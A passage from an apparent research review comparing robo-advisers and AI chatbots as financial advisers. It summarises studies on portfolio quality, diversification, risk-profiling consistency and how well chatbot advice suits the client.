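The study instead uses a model to estimate that a better adviser is worth 9.6% of the client's initial wealth. About 90% of this value comes from clients liking the service more, and better information about returns adds little. However, the model infers how much clients like the service mainly from how long they stay, so inertia or a skilled salesperson would look like a benefit to the client. Vanguard's gain is clearer. Its extra fees from clients who stayed longer were worth about 0.16% of the money invested, or $1,600 on a $1 million account.

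*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human involvement in an AI-based service helped largely by making the advice more emotionally appealing. Such reassurance is valuable if it stops a client from selling in a crash, but it can also keep them in an expensive service.

### Comparing the three services

| | Wealthfront | Amundi | Vanguard |
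|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the trades | Software | Software, after the saver approves | Software |
| Ongoing contact | No human adviser | Email alerts | Calls and meetings with an adviser |
| Cost at the time | Free under $10,000, then 0.25% a year | About €15 a year on €35,000 | 0.30% a year |
| What the outside change or rule affected | Who could join | When savers got an alert and how risky a portfolio the software proposed | Which adviser a client got |

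The estimated gains can't be used to rank the three services, because no study has offered all three to the same people and their customers were very different. Vanguard's clients were about 65 years old on average and had close to $1 million each, while many of the new Wealthfront customers had a few thousand dollars.

These studies show where each service is weak. Full automation requires no effort from customers, but they can still close their accounts. The French savers often ignored alerts when prices were falling, although each missed alert usually left the portfolio only a few points off target. Human advisers reduced the number of customers who left, but they are too expensive for small accounts. A fee of 0.30% a year on a $5,000 account is $15, which would not pay for 133 minutes of an adviser's time. The households that gained access when Wealthfront cut its minimum are therefore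 the least likely to get a human adviser.

### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbots have no minimum deposit, so they remove the barrier that kept less wealthy people out of Wealthfront. But Wealthfront's new customers got a diversified portfolio as soon as they deposited money, whereas chatbot users still have to buy one themselves. Free advice also does little for the poorest fifth of households, who have hardly anything to invest.

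The advice can be simple. In the Wealthfront study, people who already owned a target-date fund had less than a third as much to gain from the robo-adviser, which implies that buying such a fund would provide most of the benefit. The fund also rebalances itself, so the chatbot would not have to follow up. GPT-5.2's recommendations already point in this direction. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that following them would move people towards diversified funds and an equity share that falls with age.

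The French results are less relevant to an ordinary chatbot. Amundi's software had each saver's target, detected when the portfolio had drifted, emailed the saver and made the trades once they agreed. A chatbot usually responds only when asked, and it has no access to the user's holdings unless they have linked an account. With a linked account, it could detect drift, but the French evidence suggests that many users would still ignore its warnings in a falling market. Savers may also respond differently to a chatbot than to a service their employer has arranged.

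In the Vanguard study, the advisers who kept the most clients got in touch while markets were calm. Extra meetings with low-retention advisers after prices had fallen did not prevent the additional departures among their clients. A frightened investor who asks a chatbot whether to sell is likewise getting support only after prices have fallen. A chatbot might still be more persuasive than those advisers, and it is available at any hour, but none of these studies tested one.

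## Tests of the portfolios chatbots recommend

Researchers have tested whether chatbots recommend sensible portfolios by asking them for advice and comparing the answers with some standard. The results look contradictory. One study finds that the advice would improve on what people do now, another finds it too cautious, and a third finds it too risky. Nearly all of this research measures only the advice, but a study from November 2026 also tracks what a chatbot's users later bought.

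### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Choukhmane and colleagues began by having 1,000 US adults write three messages to an AI financial adviser. Participants described their finances in the first, asked how much to spend over the coming year in the second, and asked how to invest their savings in the third. The researchers kept 952 responses after removing those that were too vague or looked AI-generated. The messages were short, and only 34% of the descriptions gave a dollar amount. A typical question, according to Vereckey's MIT article *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, was where to invest $50 and then another $25 a month.

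The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and follow the chatbot's advice every year until they die. Each simulated year has four steps:

1. The researchers pick messages from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replace the figures with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 replies in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the reply into dollar amounts for spending, bonds and cash, diversified stock funds, individual stocks, and other risky assets such as gold and cryptocurrency.
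4. The simulation draws that year's investment returns, pay changes and job losses.

The third step can go wrong, as the paper's own example suggests. A simulated 26-year-old earns $62,223 after tax, and the borrowed message asks how to go out more without sacrificing savings. GPT-5.2 suggested investing 15% to 25% of pay and moving $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini put $12,445, or 20% of after-tax pay, into stock funds and $5,400 into bonds. The $5,400 equals twelve payments of $450, the midpoint of the range for the fun account, so GPT-5 Mini seems to have recorded spending money as savings. This would raise the person's saving rate from 20% to 29%. One example can't show how common the mistake is, but if it is common, the simulated savings are too high.

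The table compares what respondents reported doing with what the simulated people did. The figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper.

| | Respondents now | Following GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own any stocks | About two-thirds | Over 99% |
| Equity share of those who own stocks | About 40% | 20 to 30 points higher |
| Equity share with age | Flat or rising | Falls after 45 |
| Have less than $10,000 | Over 20% at every age | Almost nobody after 30 |

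The simulated people held almost all their stocks in diversified funds. By retirement about 40% owned some individual stocks and about 75% owned other risky assets, but those holdings averaged only 2–3% of their wealth. Young adults held fewer stocks at first because GPT-5.2 usually told them to build an emergency fund before investing. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

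The portfolio results are more convincing than the savings results because buying a diversified fund takes one decision, whereas the simulation assumes that everyone has the restraint to save a fifth of their pay every month for four decades. The simulation also leaves out housing, insurance and debt management, which make saving harder.

### Where GPT-5.2's advice fell short

Choukhmane and colleagues also compared the advice with the best possible choices in the same simulated economy and found that GPT-5.2 made people save too much. To reproduce its advice, the researchers had to assume that people value next year's spending about 4% more than this year's, whereas economists normally assume they value it less. In retirement, more than 85% of withdrawals followed the popular rule of taking out no more than 4% of savings a year, while the best choice was almost always to withdraw more. Hardly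 any respondents mentioned an inheritance, which could have justified withdrawing less.

GPT-5.2 also handled job loss poorly. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and they cut their spending by about half too, even if they had plenty of savings. People making the best choices would hardly have cut back at all. GPT-5.2 did not get people to use their emergency funds, even though it told them to build one and brought up emergency funds and other easily available money in 84% of its replies. Only 6% of respondents had mentioned the subject.

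GPT-5.2's advice included almost no rebalancing, probably because it mostly covered where to put new savings and left existing holdings alone. If rising share prices moved a portfolio from 60% to 65% in stocks, following the advice left it at about 65% on average. Real investors in an earlier study reversed roughly half of such changes. Skipping rebalancing costs little over a few years, since rebalancing was worth less than 0.1% a year in the simulations described earlier. It matters more for someone close to retirement whose portfolio has shifted towards stocks during a long boom. A target-date fund would solve the problem without further advice, but only 17% of GPT-5.2's replies mentioned one.

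A more detailed prompt fixed some of these faults. The researchers wrote an "academic" prompt that gave the person's full finances, stated assumptions about returns, taxes and Social Security, and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime planning. With this prompt, the share of retirees' withdrawals at or below 4% dropped to 9%, and spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner. Rebalancing did not improve. Few savers could write such a prompt, but a company whose chatbot is linked to customers' accounts could supply much of it automatically.

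### Why some users would end up richer

The researchers repeated the simulation using one group's messages at a time. Pay, job losses and market returns stayed the same, so any difference in wealth came from the messages and the replies.

| Messages written by | Wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $59,890 lower (4.1%) | Equity share 3.5 points lower |
| People with low financial literacy, compared with high | $45,878 lower (4.1%) | Equity share 2.4 points lower |
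| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $99,797 lower (5.7%) | Saved 4.3% less |

To find out why women's messages led to fewer stocks, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. Messages written by women led to an equity share 0.92 points lower, regardless of the label. The label "woman" lowered it by another 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the message. About two-thirds of the gap came from what people asked and one-third from how the model responded to the gender label. Labels for race made no difference.

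The dollar figures make these gaps look larger than they are. At a 5% excess return, holding 0.54 percentage points more in stocks adds less than 0.03% a year. People with fewer stocks also took less risk, so their lower average wealth overstates what they lost. The gap for people new to AI differs a little because they saved less and would have spent that money along the way. For all three groups, the difference between following the advice and having no savings plan is far larger than the difference between one user's advice and another's.

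### Chatbots against private bankers

Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, compared the portfolios chosen by chatbots and professional advisers. In late 2019 and early 2020, 190 advisers at private banks in Western Europe read descriptions of ten fictional wealthy clients and chose one of seven portfolios for each, numbered from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest). The researchers later gave the same descriptions to ChatGPT and Gemini. The advisers' average choice was 3.68. When the prompts contained no personal details about an adviser, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower.

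The published version covers nine models, including Claude. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most set-ups chose safer portfolios than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients. But some newer models took more risk than the advisers, and one GPT-5.2 set-up closely matched the advisers overall. The headline figures come from the most cautious set-up. The yearly growth rates in the table are calculated from the final amounts.

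| | Growth per year | £100,000 after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average adviser's choice, no fee | 4.3% | £230,700 |
| Average adviser's choice, 1% yearly fee | 3.3% | £190,300 |
| Most cautious chatbot, no fee | 3.2% | £189,100 |

Before fees, the chatbot's client is £41,600 worse off than the adviser's client. A typical adviser fee narrows the gap to £1,200, and the chatbot's client is better off if the adviser charges more than 1.03%.

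This comparison may still be too generous to the advisers, because it includes almost no benefit from the chatbots' lower risk. In the 2025 version, moving to the next-safer portfolio lowers returns by about one percentage point a year but lowers volatility over ten years by only about 0.35 points. With the inputs used earlier for Merton's formula (a 5% excess return and 18% volatility), giving up one point of return means holding 20 points less in stocks, which cuts annual volatility by 3.6 points. If the adviser's portfolio were ideal for an investor with a risk aversion of 3, holding 20 points less in stocks would be about as bad for that investor as losing 0.2% a year, one-fifth of the adviser's fee.

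However, a 1% fee usually pays for more than a portfolio. A private banker may also deal with tax and inheritance, or stop a client from selling in a crash, and the experiment did not measure these services.

It is also unclear whether the advisers' choices were right. Advisers who held more stocks themselves were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios, even though all the advisers were given the same ten clients. Gemini showed the same pattern when the prompt included the adviser's personal details and holdings, but not when the researchers removed them. ChatGPT showed almost no sign of it.

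### Five kinds of portfolio risk

*Biased echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) is the most critical of these studies. The researchers told ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), Gemini and Copilot that they had $10,000 to invest, and asked for a table of products with ticker symbols and amounts. The imaginary investor was 15, 30 or 50 years old and wanted to take little, some or a lot of risk. The researchers put each combination of age and risk to each chatbot ten times, which gave 270 portfolios, and compared them with a Vanguard index fund that holds stocks from around the world.

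| Risk | Chatbots' portfolios | World index fund |
|---|---|---|
| Too much in one country | Over 93% of stocks in the US | 59% |
| Too much in a few industries | Over 5% more in technology and 8% more in non-essential consumer goods | Benchmark |
| Chasing trends | Up to 28% in the three most-traded stocks of the previous three months | 9% |
| Picking stocks or active funds | Over 51% | None |
| Costs | Significantly higher | 0.07% a year |

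The researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose portfolios also exceeded the benchmark on these risks. These portfolios were even more concentrated by industry and had higher costs than the older models' portfolios. About 95% of the answers in the original test carried a disclaimer, typically telling the user to do their own research.

Some of these results depend as much on the benchmark as on the chatbots. A US investor who put everything into one fund covering the entire US market would fail the country test by a wide margin, although many sensible advisers would approve. The benchmark also contains no bonds, so when Copilot gave cautious investors a lot of government bonds, the study counted this safe choice as a concentrated industry holding, which raised the risk score. The finding on stock picking and active funds is the most serious, because idiosyncratic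 risk and high fees cost investors money at any age and in any country.

From July 2023 to January 2025, the Sharpe ratios of ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios were not significantly different from the world fund's, while Copilot's were significantly lower. Technology stocks did very well in those 18 months, which helped portfolios that held too many of them, so these returns are not conclusive evidence of how good the portfolios were.

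#### What a better prompt corrected

The researchers then added one sentence to ChatGPT's prompt, saying that the investor did not want to pay management fees. Costs did not fall significantly, and over 48% of the money still went into single stocks and active funds.

A broader instruction to avoid common mistakes, such as poor diversification and active management, worked much better. Trend chasing fell to about the benchmark's level, the share in stock picks and active funds dropped by about a third, and the US share fell to 80%. Costs fell by more than 0.06 percentage points, saving about $6 a year on a $10,000 portfolio, but stayed above the benchmark. However, investors who know to ask for diversification and passive funds already know most of what they should be learning from the chatbot.

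### Why the verdicts differ

The studies by Baeckström and Matkovskyy and by Winder and colleagues measure different things, so their results do not really contradict each other. The first measures how much risk the chatbot took when choosing from seven ready-made portfolios, so it could not pick a bad set of stocks. The second measures how well the chatbot diversified when it could choose anything. A chatbot can put too little into stocks and also choose the wrong ones.

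The results also depend on the benchmark. Choukhmane and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 mainly with people's current habits, which are much easier to beat than a world index fund, since a third of their respondents owned no stocks. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) instead used professionally managed portfolios as the benchmark. It tested recommendations from 32 models for 64 invented investors, who differed in risk preference, home country, experience, gender and interest in sustainable investing. The advice was generally suitable, and the portfolios would have performed about as well historically as the professional ones. Larger models produced portfolios that were easier to carry out and better adapted to the investor, though some results suggested home bias.

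Historical performance is weak evidence here, however. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, points out that a model's training data describes events from its training period. If a portfolio test covers those years, the model has been trained on information about which companies did well, so its results will look better than they would on future markets. This problem does not affect the finding that the models adjusted risk to the client.

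The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference in advice. Winder and colleagues asked for products with ticker symbols, which invites a list of famous companies. Choukhmane and colleagues' respondents mostly got advice about funds, and fewer than 3% of them named a ticker. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, asked several models for stock recommendations every day. The models picked undiversified portfolios of large, recently successful companies, chosen mainly for how much media attention they received. These portfolios did not earn significantly more than stocks with similar characteristics. The researchers collected the recommendations as the models made them, so the models could not have had access to later returns.

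The prompt also affects the stocks that chatbots recommend. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with a simple question, a structured one and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The recommendations contained financial misconceptions, errors carried from one step to the next, and outdated or invented information. With guidance and supervision, the models could beat the market, but that requires a user who can recognise the errors. Peat (2026), in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?*, reports that a University of Georgia study also found that chatbots gave inconsistent financial advice.

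Newer models may also be better, but nobody has given GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 the same test, so it is hard to separate the effect of better models from the effect of different questions. GPT-4o was much more capable than GPT-3.5 and still failed Winder and colleagues' test, which suggests that the question matters more than the model. The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-5.6 Terra, while ordinary ChatGPT users now get GPT-6 models.

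Fees could also change the conclusions, and most of the studies leave out the adviser's fee. A free chatbot that gives slightly worse advice than a human can still leave a client better off after fees, as the comparison with private bankers shows. The chatbot doesn't have the same fee advantage over an index fund that costs 0.07% a year.

### What one chatbot's users actually bought

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) provides the first evidence from real trades. Baldinger studied Mezzi, a US platform where people manage their own wealth, which added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Customers link their accounts at different firms to Mezzi, so she could match the assistant's answers to what each customer later bought.

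After customers started using the assistant, the share of their new purchases going into index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points, from roughly a third. Baldinger also estimated how much expected return investors lost to poor diversification at their level of risk. This annual loss shrank by 0.43 percentage points on average, or $86 a year on a $20,000 portfolio, and by 1.01 points for the investors who were least diversified at the start. These are expected gains, and the study does not show that the customers became richer.

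Customers chose when to start using the assistant, so they might already have been planning to buy more funds. Gupta, who supervised Baldinger's PhD, avoids much of this problem in *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026) by studying a natural experiment. In December 2025 Mezzi rewrote the hidden instructions that its assistant receives with every question, encouraging it to name specific investments, and reversed the change in January. The proportion of answers that recommended a purchase rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. The share of purchases going into funds rose by 8 percentage points and then fell by the same amount. Customers had no control over the timing, so the recommendations probably caused most of the change in purchases. The result is encouraging because the assistant mostly recommended funds, but a company could use the same method to sell worse investments.

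Gupta also reports that customers acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that recommended a purchase. Some of them would have bought the investment anyway. Customers were more likely to follow answers that discussed their actual holdings, but other personal details had no detectable effect. The results may therefore apply less to an ordinary chat, where the user has not linked any accounts. Mezzi's customers had also sought out a tool to manage their investments, which most people never do.

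The assistant's advice was very uniform. One Vanguard fund that covers the whole US stock market received 54% of the recommendations, though it holds 16% of the assets in its category. The fund is a good choice for an individual, but Gupta worries about what might happen if millions of people received the same advice.

### Lump sums, tax losses and wash sales

No published study seems to have tested whether chatbots give good advice on dollar-cost averaging, investing a lump sum, tax-loss harvesting or avoiding wash sales. Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation can't test this advice either. It moves forward a year at a time, so it treats $12,000 invested in January the same as $1,000 invested every month. It also taxes investment returns at a flat rate, which leaves out the differences in tax rates that matter most for harvesting.

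The closest evidence on whether chatbots recommend investing a lump sum all at once comes from *ChatGPT as a Financial Advisor* (Schlosky and Raskie, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on 21 invented cases. Schlosky and Raskie judged the answers themselves. In one case, a couple find $500,000 in cash and jewelry in the walls of their new house and plan to keep $50,000 for emergencies and invest the rest in low-cost index funds. ChatGPT approved the plan. Schlosky and Raskie criticised the answer for assuming that the couple legally owned the money and for raising possible debts without saying to pay them off first, but they did not discuss whether to invest it all at once. Because the couple had already decided on a lump sum, the case doesn't show what ChatGPT would advise someone who was undecided.

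In another case, a man with $500,000 of gambling debts wins $750,000 in a lottery. Without special instructions, ChatGPT ignored the tax on the prize and suggested how much of it to use for debts, savings and investments, including $150,000 for a diversified portfolio. If a third of the prize went to tax, he would have just enough to clear the debts and nothing to invest. When the researchers first told ChatGPT to act as a highly competent adviser with strong knowledge of tax law, it took tax into account. They found that ChatGPT-5 gave similar recommendations to GPT-4o but made fewer mistakes with numbers.

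Mind Matters (2025) describes an informal test in which four chatbots answered a question about retirement accounts. They listed contribution limits and withdrawal rules, but none suggested comparing the tax rate when the money goes in with the rate when it comes out. Tax-loss harvesting depends on the same kind of comparison, and a chatbot that overlooks it could easily recommend harvesting to a couple who pay 0% on their gains. The test asked only one question, in early 2025, and newer models may well do better.

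A proper test would be fairly easy to run because many of these questions have known answers. Researchers could give a chatbot the earlier wash sale example but leave out the automatic purchase in the IRA. A good adviser would ask about the investor's other accounts before recommending the sale. Researchers could also ask how to invest a $12,000 inheritance and check whether the chatbot first addresses how much the person should hold in stocks or just offers a monthly investment schedule that sounds safe.

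Chatbots with linked accounts might have an advantage over robo-advisers here. ChatGPT's Finances feature could in principle detect the IRA purchase at another firm and warn the investor. It is unknown whether the feature does this reliably, and an investor who depended on it would bear the cost of a mistake.

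## Tests of whether the advice suits the client

A portfolio can do well against every benchmark in the previous section and still be wrong for the client. To test suitability, researchers change one thing about a client and see whether the advice changes. The advice should change if the client has a shorter time horizon or plans to buy a house, but it should change very little with their mood when they filled in the form, and not at all with their race.

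### How little a questionnaire changes

For *Trust me, I am a Robo-advisor*, Scherer and Lehner (2022) wrote software that filled in the questionnaires of 16 German robo-advisers in June 2021. It recorded about 243,000 combinations of answers and the portfolio each one led to. The firms managed roughly three-quarters of the money in German robo-advice. Twelve offered ten portfolios or fewer, and one offered three.

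Most of the firms asked about the time horizon, income and attitude to losses. All of them asked how much the client wanted to invest, although the amount does not affect the equity share in Merton's formula. Only one asked about the client's profession, and the answer made no significant difference. Yet a civil servant with a secure salary can usually bear more stock market risk than a banker, who might lose their job in the same crash that shrinks their savings. Tertilt and Scholz (2018) studied a similar set of firms and found that many questions had no effect on the portfolio. Ross (2019), in *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, summarises that study and notes that robo-advisers follow no common standard for judging a client's attitude to risk.

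The share of stocks and other risky assets also varied widely between firms, from 0% to 30% in their lowest-risk portfolios and from 63% to 100% in their highest-risk ones. A client with €20,000 seeking the most risk could put at most €12,600 into risky assets at one firm, but the full €20,000 at five others.

Scherer and Lehner argue that firms keep the advice simple on purpose, because familiar rules win clients' trust and regulators' approval. They also suspect that firms avoid extreme portfolios for fear of lawsuits.

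Human advisers set a low standard for comparison. Scherer and Lehner cite a 2017 study by Foerster and colleagues in which client characteristics such as risk aversion, wealth and time horizon explained only 12% of the variation in advisers' recommendations. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked professionals and ordinary people how much hypothetical investors should hold in risky assets. Both groups broadly followed portfolio theory, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their recommendations.

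### The order of the answers

Even a question that affects the portfolio can mismeasure the client's risk tolerance. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, asked more than 3,000 experienced US investors how large a fall in a $100,000 investment they could tolerate over a year. When the largest loss, 40%, was at the bottom of the list, 28% of people chose it, compared with 39% when it was at the top.

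The researchers then ran a randomised trial with a Chinese robo-adviser. All 7,141 clients answered the same 11 questions, but half saw the riskiest answers first. Of that half, 57% ended up in the highest risk category, compared with 48% of the others.

The change also affected what clients bought. Among those who bought a robo-advised product, people who saw the riskiest answers first put about 3,280 yuan more into the most aggressive strategy. The average purchase was 27,840 yuan. But clients who saw those answers first were also 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy any robo-advised product, and only about a quarter of all clients bought one. Yan and colleagues suggest that the inflated scores steered people towards strategies they found too risky. The drop in buyers may partly explain the larger investments in the aggressive strategy. If the most cautious clients dropped out, the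 remaining buyers would look bolder on average even if none of them had changed their mind.

### Chatbots and bankers scoring the same clients

With human advisers, the result depends on which adviser a client sees. For *How good are LLMs in risk profiling?* (2024), Hens and Nordlie asked about 48 bankers at one Swiss bank to read ten short client descriptions and rate each client's ability to take risk from 1 to 5. For two of the clients, the bankers' ratings ranged from 1 to 5. In late 2023, the researchers gave the same descriptions to ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and Google's Bard 16 times each. ChatGPT's ratings of any one client never varied by more than two points.

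ChatGPT's average rating differed significantly from the bankers' for four clients, and Bard's for two. To estimate the cost of these differences, Hens and Nordlie assumed that the bankers were right on average and that each extra point meant 25 percentage points more in stocks. The median loss was about 0.1% a year for both chatbots, a tenth of what private banking advice typically costs in Switzerland. The largest loss from a single rating, given by Bard, was 3.1%.

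The explanations were much weaker than the ratings. Bard wrote that an engineering student was thinking about diversifying his portfolio and was willing to buy cryptocurrency, though the description mentioned neither. Both models are now obsolete, but the comparison still suggests that a chatbot's mistake could affect everyone who describes themselves in a similar way, whereas a bad banker misjudges only their own clients.

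### One answer that dominates the advice

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether chatbots use everything a client tells them. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in ten ways, including age, income, savings, debt, time horizon and risk tolerance. Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 products, such as index funds, bonds and savings accounts.

For each type of asset, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict the chatbot's allocation from the client's details. They then measured how heavily this simple model relied on each detail, as a share of the total, and combined the shares into a measure of concentration:

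concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

Here *s*₁ is the first detail's share, *s*₂ the second's, and so on. The concentration would be 0.1 if ten details counted equally and 1 if only one counted. For GPT-4o's stock allocations, risk tolerance had 88% of the weight and the concentration was 0.78. The simple model reproduced these allocations well, so these figures fairly describe how they varied.

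The table shows the share of the weight that went to stated risk tolerance.

| Model | Stocks | Stocks, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |

Ross and Lo give a range of 57% to 88% for most models, but the detailed results match that range only for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano. GPT-5.4 used a wider variety of details. For cash, for example, it sensibly relied most on how much money the client could easily access.

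Web search made the portfolios more diversified in all four models, but in the three GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike, perhaps because the models found the same current products. The researchers had to require the searches because the models almost never searched when it was optional.

High concentration isn't always a fault. Whether the client was saving for education had the most influence on the models' use of tax-advantaged accounts, as it would for a human planner, because the 20 products included college savings plans. Merton's formula uses only one fact about the client, their risk aversion, so it would score 1, the maximum on this measure. Fieberg and colleagues, whose tests of 32 models appear in the previous section, found the same reliance on risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate.

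Ross and Lo reply that suitable advice has to reflect a client's capacity for risk as well as willingness to take it, and that the models they tested mostly ignored capacity. This is a good argument, but the concentration measure can't show how much weight each should have. The finding that models mostly ignore capacity also depends on the set-up. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), researchers at Bond University in Australia asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to choose one of three portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. Risk tolerance and time horizon both had very large effects on all three models' choices, while the client's goal and income had smaller effects.

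### The same person, asked twice

Relying heavily on one answer is riskier if people don't answer consistently. A US government survey asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from "substantial" to none. Among households where the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different answer in 2009.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used these replies to test seven current models. For 800 of the households, they gave each model the person's age, education, income, wealth and risk answer from 2007, and asked what percentage to hold in stocks. They then repeated the request, changing only the risk answer to the one from 2009.

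| Model | Average change in stock share when the person's answer changed | Change per answer level | Change when the same request was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 points | 19.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.4 | 22.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.2 | 26.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.7 | 28.4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.1 | 28.5 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 4.2 |

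Suppose a client with $100,000 picks "average" risk and, two years later, the next level up. GPT-6.1 Sol's advice would then move about $26,700 into stocks. If stocks fell 30% after that, the client would lose about $8,000 more than if they had picked "average" again.

Rewording the request hardly affected these results, even when the new wording told the model to act as a fiduciary. The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people may really have changed their minds. But the swings were about as large in a second test, which used answers that 171 people in Basel and Berlin gave six months apart, with no crisis in between.

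The average swing, including households whose answer stayed the same, was 20 points for those under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 or over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and each change also had a larger effect on the models' advice, because the models limited older clients' recommended stock holdings whatever their answer.

Human advice seems to be steadier. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rumpf and colleagues in which an LLM responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as professional and lay advisers did. But steady advice doesn't necessarily suit the client, since an adviser who put every client 60% in stocks would be steady without tailoring the advice to anyone.

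### How much one answer should count

A client's answer about risk contains some information, so a good adviser should respond to it without treating it as an exact measurement. Bakshi and colleagues use a standard method from psychological testing to work out how much weight to give it.

The correlation between the two interviews was 0.47, which implies that about 47% of the variance in people's answers comes from lasting differences in attitude and 53% is noise. A person's age, income, wealth and education together predict 21% of the variance. If the noise is random, these facts can't predict it, so the whole 21% must be part of the 47% that comes from attitude.

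An adviser who already knows these facts therefore has 79 units left to learn from the answer. Of these, 26 are attitude and 53 are noise, so the adviser should act on only about a third of any difference between the client's answer and what the facts predict:

(0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

For example, if the facts suggest level 2 and the client picks level 3, the best estimate is 2.33. With this discount, GPT-6.1 Sol would move about $9,000 of the $100,000 for a one-level change in the answer, instead of $26,700. The seven models' advice changed 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this method justifies.

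That conclusion assumes that a model recommends the portfolio it rates as ideal for a given attitude when told that the answer is very reliable, and nobody can check this directly. Five of the models gave nearly the same advice with and without that message. The two Claude models responded more strongly to the answer when they received the message, so they may have been discounting the answer slightly without it.

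The calculation also treats every change of mind as noise. If the answers are more reliable than the survey suggests, the models' swings are less excessive. At a reliability of 0.57, the figure from Basel and Berlin, the swings were still 1.8 to 2.4 times too large. At 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5's swings were close to the right size and the other models' were 1.3 to 1.5 times too large.

### What one clarifying question achieved

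The simplest remedy is to warn the model that people's answers are unreliable. This reduced the swings in most models but also weakened their response to people who had really changed their minds.

To separate the two cases, Bakshi and colleagues showed the models a previous answer and a new one that was one level away for 200 of the households. In one version, the client said they had misunderstood the statements and their attitude had not changed. In the other, the client said the change was deliberate. The table shows the average change in the recommended stock share across the seven models.

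| What the model received | Client had made a mistake | Client had changed their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers, with no explanation | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| The same, plus a warning that answers are unreliable | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| The same as the first row, plus one question and the client's reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |

Without the explanation, the two clients looked identical, so no model could treat them differently. The warning toned down the advice for both. The client's reply gave the one fact that distinguished them. The models did almost as well when the researchers put the question and reply into a single message, which suggests that the information mattered more than having a conversation.

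This was a best case, because the researchers wrote the clients' replies and made them unambiguous. The question let clients say they were uncertain, but none of the scripted clients did, although real clients often would. The question also relied on a previous answer, which a new client doesn't have. In principle, an adviser could ask such a client several versions of the same question and average the answers. Averaging the answers to three equally good questions would raise the reliability from 0.47 to 0.73, but the researchers did not test this. They added three questions about specific investments, which mostly made the advice more cautious without making it more stable relative to the differences between people.

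Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots can draw out this kind of information in a real conversation, in a laboratory study with 64 participants. According to Ross and Lo's summary, the chatbots matched human advisers at finding out what clients wanted, but the advice could go wrong when they misunderstood a client's preferences. A better portfolio model would not correct those misunderstandings.

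### Same client, different chatbot

Asking a different chatbot can change the advice more than asking the same one again. In the Bond University study, each model made the same choice all five times for 83% to 92% of clients, but all three models agreed for only 73%. ChatGPT and Gemini nearly always agreed with each other, while Claude recommended the safest portfolio, with 30% in stocks, much less often. Claude also recommended riskier portfolios for education savings than for retirement savings, while the other two did the opposite. People usually need education savings sooner than retirement savings, though the researchers varied the goal and the time horizon separately.

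*One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, describes a similar pattern across 21 countries. Leading models received the same portfolio question in each country's language. The advice varied by model but was nearly the same across countries, even though the models' explanations mentioned local conditions. It also did not properly reflect the household's assets and debts, even when the question stated them.

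Some of these differences are large enough to affect a family's plans. The University of Georgia study, which Peat describes, tested the free versions of seven chatbots in August 2025. According to Quartz, their recommended emergency savings for the same household ranged from $19,500 to $37,500, or about two to four and a half months of its $100,000 gross annual income.

### Race and gender

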